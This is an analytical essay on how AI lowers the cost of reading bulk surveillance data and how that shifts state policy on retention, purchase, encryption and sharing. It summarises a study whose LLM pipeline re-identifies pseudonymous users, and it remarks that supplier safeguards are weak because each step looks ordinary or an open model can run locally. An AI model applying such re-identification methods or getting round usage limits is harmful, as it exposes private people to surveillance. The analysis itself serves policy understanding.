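# How AI Analysis of Bulk Data Changes What States Want to Collect and Restrict

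## What bulk data is and why analysis used to be the limit

Governments hold large collections of records about people whom nobody suspects of anything. Phone companies hand over call logs, intelligence services tap cables, border agencies keep travel files, and data brokers sell the location histories that phone apps produce. For decades, agencies could gather far more than their staff could read. AI systems that read text, transcribe speech and interpret images can now do much of that reading. They change an agency's analytic capability, meaning what it can learn from the data it holds at a given cost, speed and error rate. An agency that can read everything it has might next want more data, older data, data that a company holds, or messages that encryption now hides, and a different rule applies to each.

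### Bulk data, metadata and content

Bulk data are records about many people, most of whom are of no interest to the agency that holds them. After Edward Snowden leaked documents from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, in 2013, the US government asked a committee of scientists whether software could replace bulk collection. The committee's report, the National Research Council's *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015), defines bulk by the share of irrelevant people, not by the amount of data. Saving only the email of one address found on an arrested terrorist's phone is targeted collection, while saving the email of everyone with an AOL address is bulk collection. Many cases fall in between.

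A 2014 presidential directive instead defined collection as bulk if the agency used no search term to filter it. The National Research Council committee pointed out that, under this definition, filtering on the word "Syria" would count as targeted even though it catches vast numbers of people, while recording one person's line without a filter would count as bulk. An official's denial of bulk collection may therefore be true under only one of the two definitions.

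British law has no general definition of "bulk", as the human rights group Liberty (2018) noted in a submission opposing the bulk powers. But Part 7 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 does define one kind of bulk data, the bulk personal dataset. An intelligence service holds such a dataset if most of the people in it are not, and are unlikely to become, of interest to the service, and if the service keeps it electronically for analysis.

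Metadata are data about a communication other than its content, such as who contacted whom, when and from where. In the NSA's former programme that collected domestic phone records, the metadata were the two phone numbers and the date, time and duration of the call, without names or locations, according to the NSA's *The National Security Agency* (2013). The Intercept (2016), which published leaked British papers, reported that GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, also counted location data, login passwords and browsing histories as metadata.

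Even the narrow kind can reveal a good deal. In a table of six calls that the National Research Council committee made up as an illustration, one person receives a call and, nineteen seconds after it ends, rings a third number, which might mean that someone is relaying a message. Software has long been able to find such patterns because metadata come in a structured form, but content was harder to analyse. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (2026) recounts that, under a programme called SOMALGET, the NSA recorded virtually every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and stored the audio for a rolling 30 days. No staff could have listened to more than a small fraction of those recordings.

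### Four stages at which a state can act

A state can obtain data, keep them, examine them, and combine them with other data or share them. People disagree about where in this sequence the harm begins. The National Research Council committee counted data as "collected" only once an agency had stored them for more than a few hours, but acknowledged a rival view that the violation happens at capture. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, a case about British interception decided in 2021, the British government argued that the only meaningful interference came when someone selected a message for examination. The European Court of Human Rights held instead that privacy rights apply at every stage and that the intrusion grows as the process continues.

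The court used slightly different stages: interception and first storage, a mostly automated search with selectors such as an email address, a first look by a human analyst, and then the use and sharing of the result. A model that reads and summarises every message fits these stages badly, because it does during the automated search the work that the judges expected an analyst to do later, on far fewer messages.

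Agencies' strongest argument for bulk data is about keeping records. When investigators identify a new suspect, they want to know whom that person was calling last year, and they can find out only if somebody kept the records. The National Research Council committee concluded that no software can fully substitute for bulk collection for this purpose. The NSA cites the case of Khalid al-Midhar, one of the hijackers of 11 September 2001. It had intercepted some of his conversations with a safe house in Yemen but had no database that would have shown that the phone he was using was in San Diego.

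### The shortage of readers

The clearest figures on the old limit come from the FBI. Between October 2001 and December 2003, it collected 1,675,268 hours of foreign-language audio in its terrorism and espionage cases, and nobody reviewed 499,611 of them, or 30%. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, in *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Foreign Language Program* (2004), compiled these numbers from FBI data that it called imprecise. To keep up, the FBI had more than tripled its language budget in three years and taken on 626 linguists, but vetting eliminated over 90% of applicants and each successful application took about 13 months. Meanwhile, the volume of text in the main counterterrorism languages rose more than sixfold. Privacy SOS, summarising a later audit, reports that the FBI had not listened to 1.2 million of the 4.8 million hours it captured between 2006 and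 2008, and that it had fewer linguists than in 2005.

British papers from the same period describe the same problem. In a February 2010 draft obtained by The Intercept, officials warned that MI5, the domestic security service, could collect "significantly more than it is able to exploit fully" and might miss life-saving intelligence it already had. A 2009 study of one interception programme found that staff had not viewed 97% of the more than 5 million communications gathered in six months. Ministers had signed warrants against named targets for all of these communications, so the shortage of analysis affected material about known suspects as well as bulk data.

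Silkie Carlo, then a policy officer at Liberty, argued in 2016 that agencies with more data than they could analyse should not ask for wider powers. GCHQ staff had drawn the opposite conclusion in 2011, when they sought £20.8 million to improve the analytics of a metadata service and maintain its bulk storage. AI considerably weakens Carlo's argument, because an agency with enough AI capacity can analyse all the data it holds, but it does not affect Liberty's objection of principle.

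Data can also go unread for reasons other than a shortage of staff. The NSA stated in 2013 that it "touches" about 1.6% of internet traffic and selects 0.025% of that for review, or roughly four parts in a million of the whole. (The agency's own figure was ten times too low because of a multiplication error.) Some of that narrowness was deliberate. Analysts could search the domestic phone records only from a number that they had reasonable grounds to link to a foreign terrorist organisation, and extra staff would not have changed that. Equipment mattered too. At three of eight FBI offices that the Inspector General tested, full storage systems may have deleted al-Qaeda recordings before any linguist heard them. The binding limit is the one constraint (cost, staff, law, access or politics) whose removal would change what an agency does. AI removes a shortage of readers, but where the law was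 the binding limit, AI changes little unless the law also changes.

### The eight million analysts

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, told the journalist Ezra Klein in March 2026 that some intelligence agency collects so much data every year that it would need eight million analysts to process it. The figure comes up often in this debate, and New Savanna's *Government surveillance and AI (the Pentagon vs. Anthropic)* (2026) reprints that part of the interview.

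The figure of eight million comes from a speech Robert Cardillo gave in San Antonio on 5 June 2017, when he was director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US government. Breaking Defense printed the text (*Cardillo*, 2017). Cardillo said the agency would need eight million imagery analysts to go manually through the "commercial satellite imagery we expect to have over the next 20 years". The figure is a forecast for two decades of images, not one year's intake, and it does not cover phone calls, messages or files on individuals.

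Cardillo's speech to the small-satellite industry later that year, which the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency published as *Small Satellites Big Data*, repeated the estimate without the word "commercial". Federal News Network reported the estimate as six million. The estimate is best read as an illustration of scale by an official who wanted industry's help. The FBI and MI5 figures, though old, are better evidence for data about people.

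Cardillo's agency bought data and automation together. He wanted to automate 75% of analysts' tasks and described a tool that drew a coastline in under six minutes, when an analyst would need five hours. The tool used images from the satellite company Planet, and that same June the agency paid $14 million for another year of them. AI models now automate large portions of the agency's imagery analysis, according to SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*, though they are still worse than people at interpreting context.

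### What current models add

Older software could match a keyword or a phone number and map who called whom. In *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier distinguished this kind of surveillance, which computers had already made cheap, from spying, which still needed a person to listen and make sense of what people said. Current models do this work by transcribing speech, describing images, translating, and condensing thousands of documents into a page. FBI linguists needed strong language skills and cultural knowledge to catch coded words and veiled hints. Just Security notes that language models can also interpret colloquial and allusive language.

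They can also match records that share no identifier. A location trail, an anonymous forum account and a medical appointment may have no name or number in common, yet their details can point to the same person. Identifying someone from data that carry no name is called re-identification. US agencies replace Americans' names in intelligence reports with labels such as "USP1", and an analyst who wants the name must file a request. Just Security warns that a model could infer the name from context, leaving no record of a request.

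The largest change may be that analysts can ask open-ended questions about a whole dataset. One of Schneier's examples is finding everyone who plans to attend a political protest. A model that matches on meaning would find people whom a keyword search would miss because they never use the word "protest". It would also find them without anyone typing their names, and typing a name is the step that triggers the American rules on searching for citizens.

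It is much clearer that agencies could work this way than how far they already do. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* that the NSA's cybersecurity chief expects tasks that take days or weeks to go "much faster" with AI. In November 2026, Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* concluded that intelligence services appear to use AI to map relationships, predict movements and identify targets, but the group had to infer this from leaks, procurement notices and officials' speeches. The models also make mistakes, at rates that differ widely between tasks.

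New limits have replaced the old one. In May 2026 The Next Web reported that the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request because the spy agencies lacked advanced chips for their classified networks. Access to models also depends on contracts. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon did not cover the NSA at that point, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Decoder described a nearly final contract that would let the NSA use a model from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, but not to process Americans' data.

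### The policies that can move and the people who want them to

A state that wants more from its new tools, or wants to deny the same material to others, has six main policies to change.

| Policy | What the state can change | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | The retention rule, which sets how long a company or the state must or may keep data | Keep |
| Purchase | Whether agencies may buy commercially available information: personal data that anyone can buy from brokers | Obtain |
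| Merging | Whether agencies may join their datasets or search each other's | Combine |
| Encryption | Whether firms may offer end-to-end encryption, which only sender and recipient can undo, or must add client-side scanning, which checks content on the user's device before encryption or after decryption | Obtain |
| Collection mandates | Legal duties on people or companies to create, record or hand over data | Obtain |
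| Limits on foreigners | Whether rival states and their companies may buy or gather data about the country's people | Obtain (by rivals) |

The examining stage has no row because an agency can often start using a new model without any change in the law. Klein put this to Ball as the central issue, saying that what the government can do under the same statutes changes as its abilities change. Sometimes a supplier restricts how its model can be used. By Klein's account in New Savanna, the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic collapsed because officials wanted to delete a clause that barred them from using Claude to analyse commercial data collected in bulk. The officials already had access to the data and were asking for permission to analyse them with Claude.

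Different parts of a state also want different things. Intelligence services value long histories of data and secrecy, and may not need a new law. GCHQ noted in 2012 that it was "not dependent" on the surveillance bill then under discussion. Police forces needed the bill more because they were losing the ability to intercept calls as people moved to internet services. Immigration authorities want to check very large numbers of people against loose criteria. Privacy International cites reports that the US government used AI in early 2025 to review the social media accounts of student visa holders. Economic ministries worry about compliance costs, trade in data and trust in domestic technology firms, so they often disagree with the security agencies about encryption. Companies hold much of the data and supply the models, so they can resist, comply or sell.

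Legislatures and courts can block or permit a shift, often for their own reasons. Section 702, the law under which the NSA collects foreigners' communications with the help of American companies, lapsed in June 2026. Just Security attributes the lapse to a dispute over an intelligence nomination and long-standing disagreements over reform, not to AI, and adds that Congress has not addressed AI in the programme. The European Court of Human Rights accepted bulk interception as a valuable way to find new threats, but made its approval depend on safeguards.

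To judge a particular state, an analyst first estimates how much the new tools change what its agencies can learn and which data become more valuable as a result. Earlier advances in data analysis give a rough idea of how often such gains led to new demands. The analyst then considers the legal limits, followed by each policy in the table. It makes sense to choose signals only after these steps. Signals are observable events that are more likely if a policy shift is coming than if it is not, and the analyst weighs them against the chance of a trigger event, meaning an attack, scandal or crisis that makes the change politically possible.

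## Estimating how much cheaper and more accurate AI makes analysis

To judge a claim that AI lets an agency read everything it holds, an analyst needs to know the cost of processing one record and the error rate of the results, which is usually harder to find.

At Google's August 2026 prices, using AI to transcribe the 499,611 hours of recordings that the FBI had not reviewed by the end of 2003 would cost about $28,000. Suppliers charge for AI models by the token, a small unit of text, sound or image. Google's developer page *Media resolution* gives 25 tokens per second of audio, or 90,000 an hour. Google charged $0.30 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a low-cost model, so an hour of speech cost 2.7 cents to process. A transcript of perhaps 12,000 tokens, at $2.50 per million output tokens, would add 3 cents.

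Besides the price, the analyst needs to know how often the model would mistranscribe speech on a bad line or miss a code word. This requires a test on similar material that reports both recall and precision. Recall is the share of real cases that the system finds, and precision is the share of its positive answers that are correct. A system can do well on one and badly on the other, so a single "accuracy" figure is hard to interpret. If every record contains something to find, dividing the cost per record by recall gives the cost of one correct result.

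### What it cost to follow someone before AI

Surveillance had become much cheaper before language models arrived. *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimated what US federal agents would spend to track a suspect's car for 28 days.

| Method | Cost for 28 days | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars with one agent in each | $184,800 | $275 |
| One car with two agents, following a radio beeper | $70,760 | $105.30 |
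| GPS device wired into the suspect's car | $240 | $0.36 |
| Location data from the phone company (Sprint, the cheapest) | $30 | $0.04 |

Almost all of the saving comes from labour. Tracking with a beeper still takes two agents on duty around the clock, while a GPS device takes two agents an hour to install and another hour to remove. In *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 Supreme Court case about GPS tracking, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the greatest protections of privacy before computers were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical".

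Bankston and Soltani proposed a rule of thumb for courts that a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth as much as the old one or less. They admitted that the factor of ten was somewhat arbitrary, but it is still a useful threshold for an analyst because a saving of that size can turn a method reserved for important cases into a routine one. Their figures cover only the cost of acquiring the location data. They exclude equipment and the time someone spends studying the data, and AI now lowers the cost of that study.

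### Re-identifying people from what they write

The most detailed evidence on both cost and error concerns re-identification. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs) can find the person behind a pseudonymous account. They started with 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A model removed names, links and other direct identifiers from each user's profile, and an AI agent then searched the web for the person. The agent named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, a precision of 90%.

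Each profile cost between $1 and $4, so each correct identification cost about $1.50 to $6. The researchers estimate that the same work could take a human investigator hours, and Bankston and Soltani put an FBI agent's time at $50 an hour.

The agent did worse with people who reveal less. It found 9 of 36 Reddit users who had asked for advice on their software careers, which raises the cost to between $4 and $16 per correct name. Among 25 academics on Reddit, it found 13 but named 5 wrongly. It also named 11 of 33 scientists from a set of interviews that Anthropic had published with identifying details removed. The researchers judged 9 of those names to be right but could not confirm them.

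For larger tests, the researchers built a system with four stages:

1. A model extracts identifying details from a person's posts, such as their city, profession and hobbies.
2. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar people end up close together, and retrieves the nearest candidates.
3. A stronger model compares those candidates and picks one or none.
4. The system ranks its matches by confidence, and the operator sets a threshold below which it makes no guess.

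This arrangement keeps costs down because the expensive model processes only a short list. Raising the threshold gives fewer but more reliable matches, so the results depend on the precision the operator wants.

| Test | People sought | Candidates | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision | Older method at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profiles matched to Hacker News accounts | 987 | about 89,000 | 54.2% | 45.1% | 0.1% |
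| Reddit users matched across film forums | 9,781 | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Reddit users matched to their own posts after a one-year gap | 5,000 | 10,000 | 67.3% | 38.4% | 0.2% |

The older method adapts a 2008 technique that matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. It needs structured data and fails almost completely on ordinary posts. In the LinkedIn test, using a reasoning model to compare candidates raised recall at 99% precision from 4.4% to 45.1%, so better models seem to help most when an agency can tolerate very few mistakes.

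The film test was hard because the system had only people's opinions about films to work with. Even there, recall at 90% precision rose from 3.1% for people who had mentioned one film in both places to 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more. The number of candidates mattered less. In the LinkedIn test, recall fell from 68% among 1,000 candidates to 55% among 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate this trend to 45% among a million and 27% among 100 million, but the larger pool is about a thousand times the size of any they tested.

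These results probably overstate how many truly anonymous people the method would find. People who link their accounts publicly care less about hiding, and every person in the main tests had a match in the pool. The models may also have seen some of the posts in training. On the other hand, an intelligence agency would have private records that the researchers lacked.

Suppliers could try to block this kind of use, which would raise the cost for an agency that depends on their models. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic, because each step looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking. In a personal post, *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), an OpenAI researcher is more optimistic, arguing that imperfect safeguards can still stop surveillance on a mass scale. That seems right for an agency that sends millions of requests to a supplier's monitored service, but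 it would not apply to one that runs an open model on its own computers.

Inferring a person's traits is easier than finding their name. Lermen and colleagues cite AutoProfiler, a system of four AI agents that extracted personal attributes from pseudonymous accounts with 85% to 92% accuracy. Errors build up when a search combines several traits. If a search uses five traits, and a model is right about each one 90% of the time with independent errors, it gets all five right for only 59% of people.

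Video analysis has reached a similar level. Gemini 3.7 Flash answered questions about hour-long videos with roughly 90% accuracy for close to $0.10 a question, according to Google figures reported by the trade news site PPC Land in September 2026.

### Reading every camera in the United States

In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, a March 2026 essay prompted by the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated that having AI watch every security camera in the United States would cost about $30 billion a year. He assumed 100 million cameras, one frame every ten seconds from each, 1,000 tokens per frame and $0.10 per million tokens. Each camera would then produce 3.15 million frames a year, or 3.15 billion tokens, which would cost $315 to process. The total for all the cameras is $31.5 billion, which Patel rounded down.

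The number of cameras is plausible. The research firm IHS Markit counted 70 million in 2018 (CBS News, *Video surveillance in U.S. described as on par with China*) and forecast 85 million by 2021 (Biometric Update, *Surveillance cameras to reach 1 billion by 2021*).

The token count could be much too high or about right, depending on the image quality an agency needs. Google counts 1,120 tokens for a still image by default but 70 for a frame of video at its standard setting. Seventy tokens may be enough to notice a crowd but too few to read a number plate.

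Patel's price was real but low. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of token prices, records that Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 per million input tokens in February 2025. Google charged more for its later low-cost models, listing Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at $0.25 in May 2026 and its successor at $0.30. Patel also left out the price of output. A model that analyzes camera footage has to produce some text, and output tokens cost several times as much as input tokens.

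| Change to Patel's assumptions | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| None | $31.5 billion |
| 70 tokens per frame | $2.2 billion |
| $0.30 per million input tokens | $95 billion |
| 70 tokens per frame and $0.30 per million | $6.6 billion |
| 1,120 tokens per frame and $0.30 per million | $106 billion |
| A 50-token note on every frame, at $2.50 per million output tokens | adds $39 billion |

A measurement on real footage falls above this range. The GDELT Project's *Gemini 3 Flash* reports that a full day of one television channel came to 9.1 million tokens at low resolution, close to the 8.6 million a day that Patel assumed for a camera. Gemini 3 Flash processed it for $4.55, compared with 86 cents at Patel's price. At $4.55 a day each, 100 million cameras would cost $166 billion a year. Specialised services can cost even more. Google Cloud's *Video Intelligence API pricing* lists $0.10 a minute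 for labelling the contents of stored video, about 170 times Patel's price.

Patel expected the bill to shrink quickly because a given level of AI ability "gets 10x cheaper year over year". That rate is at the top of the range in *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), which found that the price of reaching a fixed score on hard benchmarks fell by a factor of five to ten a year between April 2024 and November 2025. The research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated a factor of 9 to 900 a year, but doubted that the fastest falls would last. For the least capable models on a test of science questions, *The Price of Progress* found a factor of only 1.7. Describing a camera frame is a fairly simple task, so its price may fall at closer to that slower rate.

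In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) looked at what customers of a large marketplace for AI models paid and found that the price, adjusted for quality, fell by 71% a year, or a factor of about 3.4. After four years, Patel's $31.5 billion becomes $3 million if prices fall tenfold each year, about $220 million at the rate that Zhang and colleagues found, and $3.8 billion if they fall by a factor of 1.7 each year.

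Nearly all of the price drop that Zhang and colleagues measured came from new models, and the list prices of models already on sale hardly changed. Customers therefore save only if they switch to newer models. A security agency that takes a year to approve a model for a classified network would get the lower prices late.

Patel's estimate also omits everything needed to get frames to the model. CBS News reported that cameras in the US were most common in private businesses such as shops, hotels and offices. A government would have to buy those feeds, persuade the owners to share them or compel them by law, so access is more likely to be the main constraint than the price of tokens. The government would also have to transmit and store the frames. At 100 kilobytes each, a year's worth would take up about 32 billion gigabytes.

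Computing capacity is another constraint. The plan requires about 6,000 trillion tokens a week, roughly 37 times what the whole marketplace in Zhang and colleagues' study handled in October 2026. That marketplace is only a small part of the industry, but a customer of that size could not count on today's prices.

A government would not need to watch every camera. At Patel's prices, watching 100,000 cameras in one city would cost $31.5 million a year, which a large police force might already be able to afford.

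### The false-alarm problem

Low costs make it tempting to screen a whole population for a few dangerous people. Suppose a country of 330 million contains 3,000 real targets, and a system detects 99% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. It would find 2,970 targets but also flag about 330,000 innocent people, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

Lermen and colleagues give a general formula for this effect:

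precision = πR ÷ (πR + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of people searched for who have a match in the data, and R is recall. W is the share of people with a match for whom the system picks the wrong one, and F is the share of people without a match for whom it returns one anyway. In the screening example, W is zero, π is about one in 110,000 and F is one in 1,000. When π is that small, the share of flags that are correct depends mostly on F. For half of the flags to be correct, the system could wrongly flag only about nine people in a million.

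To be reasonably confident that a system is this reliable, an agency would have to run it on more than 300,000 people known to be innocent without a single false flag. Lermen and colleagues estimate that when only one person in 10,000 has a match, their method would still find at least 9% of the people who have one, at 90% precision. By their formula, that requires a false-match rate of about one in a million, but they tested only about 5,000 people who had no match, too few to confirm a rate that low. They acknowledge that their estimates vary a lot when matches are rare.

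A second automated check that removed 99% of the false flags and kept all the true ones would leave 3,300 innocent people flagged alongside the 2,970 targets, so nearly half of the flags would be correct. If it removed only 90% of them, 33,000 innocent people would still be flagged, and about one flag in twelve would be correct.

The second figure is more realistic for a check that uses the same records as the first check. If one model flags a crime novelist because of their messages, another model reading those messages may well make the same mistake. A good second check needs independent information, such as travel, bank records or contacts, about all 333,000 flagged people, nearly all of whom are innocent.

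Cost also gives an agency that screens a population a reason to ask for more data, even if the first dataset was meant to be enough. At the 2014 prices, following every flagged person by car for 28 days would cost about $61 billion, while buying their phone locations would cost $10 million. Officials can argue, with some justification, that the extra records protect innocent people from a visit by the police. Critics can reply that those people came under suspicion only because of the screening.

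### Common mistakes in these estimates

Benchmark scores may not predict performance in the field, though analysts often treat them as if they do. Epoch AI warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere, so part of the measured fall in cost may be an artefact of the benchmarks. Accuracy also depends on the type of material. Lermen and colleagues describe a 2024 Swiss study in which language models re-identified people well from Wikipedia text, but even the best models struggled with anonymised court decisions.

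The price of tokens is only part of the total cost. Staff, secure computers, data licences and investigating flags can each cost more than the model. The cheapest model is also not always good enough. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the most capable models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger and used more tokens to reason. An agency that insists on the best available system may therefore pay more each year, even as the price of any given level of ability falls.

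Models can also be overconfident. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* cites a study of five language models that overestimated the probability that their answers were correct by 20% to 60%. If an agency sets its threshold by the model's stated confidence, it will get more false positives than it planned for. The agency has to check that confidence against known outcomes, which are scarce in counterterrorism.

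Human review is the usual answer to these problems, but reviewers tend to accept a system's output, a habit known as automation bias. Just Security adds that an analyst may fear blame for ignoring a correct flag more than for acting on a false one. A reviewer who approves most flags removes far fewer than 99% of the false ones. People wrongly flagged may lose an immigration benefit or end up on a watchlist that is nearly impossible to challenge.

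## Working out which data become worth collecting or keeping

Cheaper analysis adds far more value to recorded calls, which once needed a linguist, than to phone metadata, which software could already search. To judge what an agency will want next, an analyst has to consider the falling cost of analysis alongside each dataset's other costs and its benefits.

### An illustrative model

A dataset is worth having if its leads are worth more than the cost of obtaining, storing and analysing the records, plus the legal and political trouble that comes with them:

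Net value = N × (q × v − k − s × T − a) − L

The values in the table are purely illustrative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of records | 1 billion |
| q | Chance that a record yields a lead | 1 in a million |
| v | Value of a lead | $10,000 |
| k | Cost of obtaining a record | $0.001 |
| s | Cost of storing a record for a year | $0.0005 |
| T | Years kept | 2 |
| a | Cost of analysing a record | $1 or $0.002 |
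| L | Legal and political cost | Left open |

The average record is worth one cent (q × v). Obtaining it and storing it for two years costs 0.2 cents, which leaves 0.8 cents for analysis. At the $50 an hour that Bankston and Soltani used for an FBI agent's time, $1 buys about 72 seconds, roughly enough for a person to skim one record. The agency would lose $992 million if analysis cost $1 a record, but would gain $6 million, before subtracting L, if it cost $0.002.

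L is the hardest term to estimate. It includes court cases, compliance staff, companies that stop cooperating and the damage from a scandal. When analysis costs $1, L hardly matters, because the dataset wouldn't be worth having even if L were zero. At $0.002, the dataset is worth having unless L is more than $6 million. As analysis gets cheaper, a legal rule that had no effect on an agency's decisions for years can therefore become the binding limit, even if its text stays the same.

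The same formula gives the lowest rate of leads at which records are still worth collecting. If analysis costs $1 per record, the agency needs about one lead in every 10,000 records. At $0.002, it needs one in 2.5 million, so it can justify collecting data on people who are 250 times less likely to matter. If analysis were free, it would need one in 5 million. Further cuts in the cost of analysis could therefore at most double the agency's reach, and after that it would gain more from cheaper access or storage. In this example, most of the pressure would then fall on the rules about obtaining data.

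The formula also assumes that every lead is real. Suppose a model wrongly flags one record in 1,000 and each flag costs $10 to check. Checking them adds a cent per record, or $10 million in total, and turns the $6 million gain into a $4 million loss. The agency can set a stricter threshold, but then it misses real leads and q falls. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) calls this choice "the autocrat's calibration dilemma", though a democratic agency faces it too.

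On this reasoning, the appeal of common kinds of data changes by very different amounts.

| Data | Main limit before AI | Effect of cheaper analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Phone metadata | Law and access | Small, unless the agency links them to other data |
| Recorded calls in foreign languages | Linguists' time | Large |
| Camera footage | Viewers' time | Large, but private owners hold many of the feeds |
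| Location histories without names | Matching a trail to a person | Large where other records exist to match against |
| End-to-end encrypted messages | Access to the content | None until someone can decrypt them |

### Keeping data before anyone can read them

An agency that expects the price of analysis to fall has a reason to keep records it cannot yet afford to analyse. Suppose analysis costs $1 a record today and the price falls by 90% each year. The table shows the net value of the billion records, before L, if the agency stores them and analyses them once, in the year given.

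| Year of analysis | Cost per record | Records keep their value | Records lose 20% a year | Records lose half a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.10 | −$91.5 million | −$93.5 million | −$96.5 million |
| 2 | $0.01 | −$2.0 million | −$5.6 million | −$9.5 million |
| 3 | $0.001 | $6.5 million | $1.6 million | −$2.3 million |
| 4 | $0.0001 | $6.9 million | $1.0 million | −$2.5 million |
| 5 | $0.00001 | $6.5 million | −$0.2 million | −$3.2 million |

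If the cost of analysis falls tenfold each year, storing data that are useless today pays off by year three, provided the data keep most of their value. That rate is optimistic, though. At the rate Zhang and colleagues measured, a factor of about 3.4 a year, storing records that keep their full value would pay off in year five. At a factor of 1.7, it would take until year eleven.

How quickly data lose value matters at least as much as the price of analysis. In this example, records that lose half their value each year never become worth keeping, however cheap analysis gets. Real rates must vary widely. A fingerprint or a family tie stays useful for decades, while a planned meeting place may be worthless the next day. Pressure to keep data longer is therefore likely to be strongest for data that identify people or show lasting relationships.

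The agency does not need to be confident about future prices. Storing the billion records for three years costs $1.5 million. If the price reaches $0.001, analysing them brings in $9 million. Otherwise, the agency can delete them unread and lose only the storage cost. For data it already holds, a one-in-six chance of the price falling that far justifies keeping them. If the records lose 20% of their value a year, the chance has to be at least about 36%. Officials can therefore have a sound reason to ask for a longer retention period years before they have the tool to analyse the data.

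An agency can also use stored data to answer questions that nobody had thought of when it collected the data. Schneier, in *AI and Mass Spying*, gives the example of searching old location data for pairs of phones that moved towards each other, turned off, and turned back on an hour later while moving apart. That pattern might indicate a secret meeting.

Intelligence officials argued for keeping data indefinitely well before language models existed. Gus Hunt, then the CIA's chief technology officer, told a conference in 2013 that the value of a piece of information becomes clear only when something later connects with it. According to HuffPost's *CIA's Gus Hunt On Big Data*, he concluded that "we fundamentally try to collect everything and hang on to it forever". AI strengthens this argument but did not create it, so not every request for longer retention is a result of AI.

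American law already makes an exception to retention limits for material that an agency cannot yet read. A statute published by GovInfo sets a five-year limit on keeping certain communications to or from Americans, but exempts those that are "enciphered or reasonably believed to have a secret meaning". NSA procedures quoted in emptywheel's *Keith Alexander's Secret Lie* allow the agency to keep enciphered messages for as long as they are useful in codebreaking. The same logic would support an exemption for data that are merely too expensive to analyse.

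There is a good case against such an exemption. L probably rises with T, because an old archive can leak and a later government may use it for purposes the original one ruled out. The people in the records also bear most of that risk, so an agency that considers only its own interests will keep data too long.

### Looking people up and training models

Agencies hold data for two different purposes. An officer may want to look up a person, or engineers may want examples to train a model.

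To look people up, an agency needs identifiers, up-to-date records and coverage of nearly everyone, since any missing file may be the one it needs. Training a model doesn't depend on any particular person's record. A varied sample with correct labels can be more useful than a complete file, and engineers can often remove the names. Once the agency deletes the dataset, it can no longer search it, but a model trained on that data keeps much of what it learned. A retention rule that effectively limits searches may therefore do little about a model trained before the deletion deadline.

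The formula fits the first purpose better than the second. Training data are valuable because they help a model find leads in other datasets. If better examples raised q from 1 to 1.1 in a million, the agency would find another 100 leads, worth $1 million, in a billion records. It would gain again with each further dataset of that size. Agencies that already hold a lot of data therefore have the most to gain from training data.

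Intelligence agencies tend to lack the right kind of examples for AI to learn from. An essay on the intelligence-policy site about:intel describes Skynet, an NSA programme that learned from the phone records of a few known terrorist couriers and then searched the records of 55 million Pakistanis for similar behaviour. It picked out Ahmed Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist who reported on the Taliban and al-Qaeda and whose travel and calls resembled a courier's. The programme had too few confirmed couriers to learn from, and more bulk data would not have fixed that. The essay also cites noisy recordings, rare dialects and secrecy rules that stop departments from sharing labelled examples.

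about:intel expects a shortage of training data to give intelligence agencies a reason to collect even more, and to share data or trained models with foreign partners. Oversight bodies may find this sharing hard to inspect. Britain's intelligence services have cited AI training when asking for looser rules on bulk personal datasets. Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes' AI Innovation Advantage* (2022) reports research by the economist David Yang and his colleagues, who found that firms building facial recognition for local police in China receive large amounts of surveillance data, which improve their products.

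An analyst can often tell from an agency's request whether it wants data for searches or for training a model. A request for everyone's current records with names attached suggests searches, even if officials say the data is for model development. Training is more likely if the agency asks for a labelled sample, or for permission to keep a model after deleting its data.

### Reasons to collect less

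Cheap analysis can also reduce how much data an agency keeps. In the worked example, an agency could read each record on arrival and keep one in a thousand, which would save almost all of the $1 million in storage costs and probably reduce L. An about:intel essay says agencies present this sorting as a gain for privacy, but objects that machine analysis gives the state power over people even if no official reads their messages.

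Both points can be true. Filtering discards data that could answer questions nobody has asked yet, which is what Hunt wanted to keep. An agency that means to filter should be willing to accept short deadlines for deleting the data it filters out, so its position on deletion is a fair test of its sincerity.

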